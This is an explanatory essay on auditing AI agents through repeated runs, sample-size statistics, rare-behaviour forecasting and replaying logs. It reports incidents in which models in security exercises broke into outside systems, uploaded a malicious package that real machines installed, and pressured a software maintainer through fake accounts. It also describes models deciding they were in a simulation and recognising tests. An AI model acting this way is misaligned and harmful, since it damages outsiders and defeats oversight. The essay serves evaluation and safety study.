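An auditor who can rerun the system doesn't have to rely on past behaviour and can use the two-step test from the route example, varying the search and then the goal. For an agent, the auditor first decides what to count, such as purchases of laptop A, and repeats the original task unchanged, because identical runs often end differently. The auditor can then vary the search by changing the order of the options, the seed, the wording of the request and the search budget.

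Suppose laptop A has the longer battery life and laptop B is lighter. The table gives the share of runs in which an imaginary agent buys A:

| Request | A first, normal budget | B first, normal budget | A first, triple budget | B first, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest laptop | 70% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Longest battery life | 95% | 60% | 96% | 92% |

With the normal budget, reversing the order changes A's share by 50 points for one request and 35 for the other, and changing the request shifts it by 25 or 40 points, depending on the order. With triple the budget, reversing the order changes A's share by at most 5 points, while changing the request shifts it by more than 80. This agent pursues the user's goal when it has time to look at both laptops, and its earlier mistakes came from stopping too soon.

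If the agent instead bought A in about 70 per cent of runs regardless of the order, budget or request, it would seem to favour something about A itself, such as the shop that sells it.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. With 200 runs in each cell, a 50-point difference is almost certainly real, but the difference between 15 and 10 per cent could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference that small, the auditor would need about 700 runs in each cell. It can take fewer runs to vary everything at random in every run and estimate each effect afterwards, as Besbes and colleagues did with their shop pages.

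A change in wording is harder to classify than a change in order or seed because it can also change the goal. For example, "a light laptop" and "the lightest laptop" are different requests. An auditor could ask several people to confirm that two versions of a request mean the same thing before treating the change as neutral.

An audit should include computation budgets at least as large as those in real use, because the budget can affect what an agent is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual limits on computation changes how difficult a task agents can solve. An agent that never finds a shortcut within 100 steps might find one within 1,000.

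### How many runs are enough?

If a behaviour has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the auditor cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence after n runs without the behaviour:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 such runs, the limit is about 1 per cent. That says little about rarer behaviour:

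| True rate | Chance that 300 runs miss it | Chance that 3,000 runs miss it | Chance that 30,000 runs miss it | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | almost 0% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% | 100 |

A small test can miss even fairly common behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. If every run had the same 8.2 per cent chance of such action, a test of ten runs would have had a 43 per cent chance of missing it. The models may have had very different rates, which is a reason to report each model's rate separately.

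Runs may also not be independent. Suppose an auditor takes ten points from old logs and replays each 30 times. If the starting point completely determined what happened next, the 300 replays would count as only ten observations, and if all ten were clean, the limit would be 26 per cent instead of 1. In most cases the starting point will partly determine what happens, so adding starting points usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

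Auditors can save effort by doing more runs where the results are uncertain. AISI's optstop tool continues tests with high uncertainty and stops those whose estimates are precise or stable enough. The auditor should set such a rule in advance. An auditor who stops after 50 clean runs because they look reassuring has only ruled out rates above about 6 per cent.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

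An average rate can hide a few dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. The average rate is 1 in 20,000, and an auditor who tries 300 random prompts has a 97 per cent chance of never using a dangerous one, in which case repeating those 300 prompts would not help.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) looks at each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour in question. It uses the highest probabilities in a sample to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. According to the paper, this method covers broader classes of behaviour than the closest earlier work, which forecast the chance of producing one specific token.

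Suppose an auditor finds that the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 prompts, 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If it keeps rising in proportion to the number of prompts, a million prompts should include one that produces the behaviour about 1 per cent of the time. The auditor could then forecast a serious problem without having observed the behaviour.

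An auditor can calculate the probability that a model produces a specific piece of text by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token, so measuring a probability of 1 in a million doesn't take a million runs. This is much harder for an agent, because it can do the same harm through many different sequences of actions and its later steps depend on what its tools return.

Any such forecast also assumes that the trend continues and that real users' prompts resemble the sample. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain company's name and no test prompt contains that name, the highest values in the sample may not reveal the problem.

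### Replaying a run from a chosen point

To find out why a particular run went wrong, an auditor can cut the log at a chosen action, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. Repeating the whole task may not help, because most new runs will never reach the same situation. The auditor can then edit the log before the cut to test whether a particular fact or instruction made a difference.

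Anthropic used this method in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. As a security exercise, each model was supposed to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models' own statements did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. The models' answers also depended on how investigators asked. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to one set of questions, and in 27 per cent when investigators described the question as a private note.

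In one of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into several machines near its target, then noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. Someone who read only the original log might overestimate how committed the model was to avoiding real companies.

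That figure doesn't show how long the model would usually have continued. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 43 per cent. If the replays that continued past the first ten actions never stopped, that chance would still be 5.5 per cent. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

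The evidence in front of the model still affected whether it stopped. It stopped in none of the replays when the company's name was replaced with an invented one, and in all of them when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real. The original decision to stop therefore depended both on the model noticing that the company was real and on chance.

Anthropic also added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. It had probably kept searching for targets partly because its original instructions gave it no acceptable way to stop.

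### Was the attack a lucky draw?

Claude Mythos 5's run was more serious. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent.

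Only a completely explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload a package.

Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The wording stayed the same, but its position changed:

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
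|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The first four rows had the same goal in the instructions, so most of the variation among them comes from where the reminder appeared. But the last row shows that the instruction mattered too. An auditor who tested only one position might report that the model respects limits on its task, if it was the first, or that it usually ignores them, if it was the fourth.

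The direction of a model's mistakes is another clue. Random errors in reading evidence should sometimes make an agent too cautious and sometimes too bold. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described only about 1 per cent that way. Nearly all its errors favoured continuing, which is hard to explain as random error.

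Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the simulation is realistic, the original attack was typical of Mythos 5 in this situation rather than an accident of search.

Anthropic found that all the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. These results fit an agent that pursues its assigned task and gives too little weight to the harm it may cause. They are much harder to reconcile with an agent that values harm for its own sake, since explicit evidence and recent reminders often stopped the harmful behavior.

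Anthropic did not rerun the whole trajectory in its replays, so a model might have continued misbehaving simply because the log already contained misconduct. Another model simulated the tool outputs in longer replays, and language models classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the exact rates.

Deleting one sentence from a model's reasoning can also mislead an auditor, because the model may write the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is to removal. If an auditor removes "this is only a simulation" and the model keeps returning to it, one deletion is a weak test of whether the idea affects its actions. The auditor would have to keep removing it, or compare replays where the idea returned with those where it didn't.

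### AISI's replay study

The most serious of the ten runs in AISI's exercise also involved Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model in simulated copies of the original exercise. They analysed its actions and reasoning there, and asked it about the limits of its task.

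In these copies, the model often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. If avoiding such harm had been an important part of its goal, it should not have attacked in those situations.

It is not clear why the model attacked anyway. It often reasoned that the people were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. It might have believed these justifications, or they might have had little influence on what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though these problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that it thinks the situation is simulated.

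Their results also help distinguish this behaviour from the order effects in shopping agents. A shopping agent that switches to the better product when the list is reversed is responding to its goal but searching badly. Mythos 5 often attacked even though it could recognise, when asked, that real people would be harmed. Limited search may explain why it considered this plan, but is a weaker explanation for why it didn't reject the plan.

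### What should an auditor ask for?

A system's operator can make most of these tests possible by keeping the right records:

| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, scaffold and tools, with all settings | Whether a later replay uses the same system |
| Options in the order they arrived, with times | Whether the agent had seen a better option when it chose |
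| Seeds and hardware | How much of the run can be repeated exactly |
| Budget used and reason for stopping | Whether the agent finished or ran out of time |
| Discarded attempts and their scores | How many tries produced the accepted answer |
| Everything the model could read at each step | Whether it still had the relevant instruction |

Operators are probably most tempted to discard failed attempts, but an auditor can't tell from the log of a successful run alone whether it was the agent's first try or its twentieth. The discarded attempts may also contain the misconduct. If an agent deletes a customer's file in a failed attempt and succeeds on the next, a record of only the accepted work would omit the deletion.

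The text available to the model can also change during a long run, because scaffolds often compact the conversation by replacing earlier parts with a summary to save space. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model had almost stopped acknowledging possible real-world harm when asked, but after one compaction it acknowledged it in about 40 per cent of answers. An auditor who replayed the run with the full conversation instead of the summary would be testing a different input.

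Complete records are useful only if someone can find the relevant ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

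The records should also include what the tools returned. A website may have changed by the time of the audit, and an auditor cannot safely repeat an attack on a real company to see how its server responds.

### What replay cannot settle

Even with good records, a replay may not reproduce the original run. Server load can change a language model's answers even at temperature zero, and an operator may not have recorded which other requests the server was processing. The auditor can still estimate how often similar runs misbehave, but may never know whether a tiny numerical difference changed the original run.

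A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the simulated version of Anthropic's exercise, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

A model that recognises a test might behave well because it knows somebody is watching, or attack because it thinks nothing is at stake. AISI says it cannot rule out this kind of effect in its sabotage tests. If a model recognises every test, even 30,000 clean runs only give an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in tests.

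Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI ran an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to conceal where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. An auditor can make tests more realistic and compare them with logs from ordinary use, but neither step can prove that the model did not detect the test.

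A stable answer can also be arbitrary. In the kidney exchange study, changing the solver's seed did not change its plan, although many other plans were equally good. Forbidding a solver's first answer reveals such ties. An auditor can do much the same with an agent by removing the option it chose and checking whether its next choice serves the user equally well. If it does, the agent's consistency shows only that it breaks the tie the same way each time, perhaps by taking the first option in a list.

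### Who is responsible for a rare draw?

A deployer, the company or person who puts a system to use, usually decides how many times it runs. If a harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance in each run, a deployer who allows a million runs should expect about 100 cases, even if it could fairly call any one of them a freak result. The deployer also chooses the budget, the number of retries and what the agent can reach, and normally benefits from the runs that go well.

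Distinguishing a goal from an accident of search still helps in deciding what to fix. If an agent causes harm because it stops too early, a larger budget or a required check may be enough. But a larger budget could make things worse if the agent is looking for a way around its limits. A model that disregards harm to outsiders probably needs different training, and its operator needs to restrict what it can do until it gets that training.

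Several organisations may share responsibility. In the Anthropic incidents, an outside partner built the exercises, a configuration error left the internet connection open, and Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but adds that Claude should behave appropriately when other protections fail. AISI similarly says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

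The legal position is less clear. The Record, a news site, reports that these and similar incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure. A court or regulator would have little evidence for answering them if the operator kept no seeds, discarded the failed attempts and could not say which model version was running. The harm to the person whose project or server an agent attacked is the same whether or not the agent would have done it with another seed.
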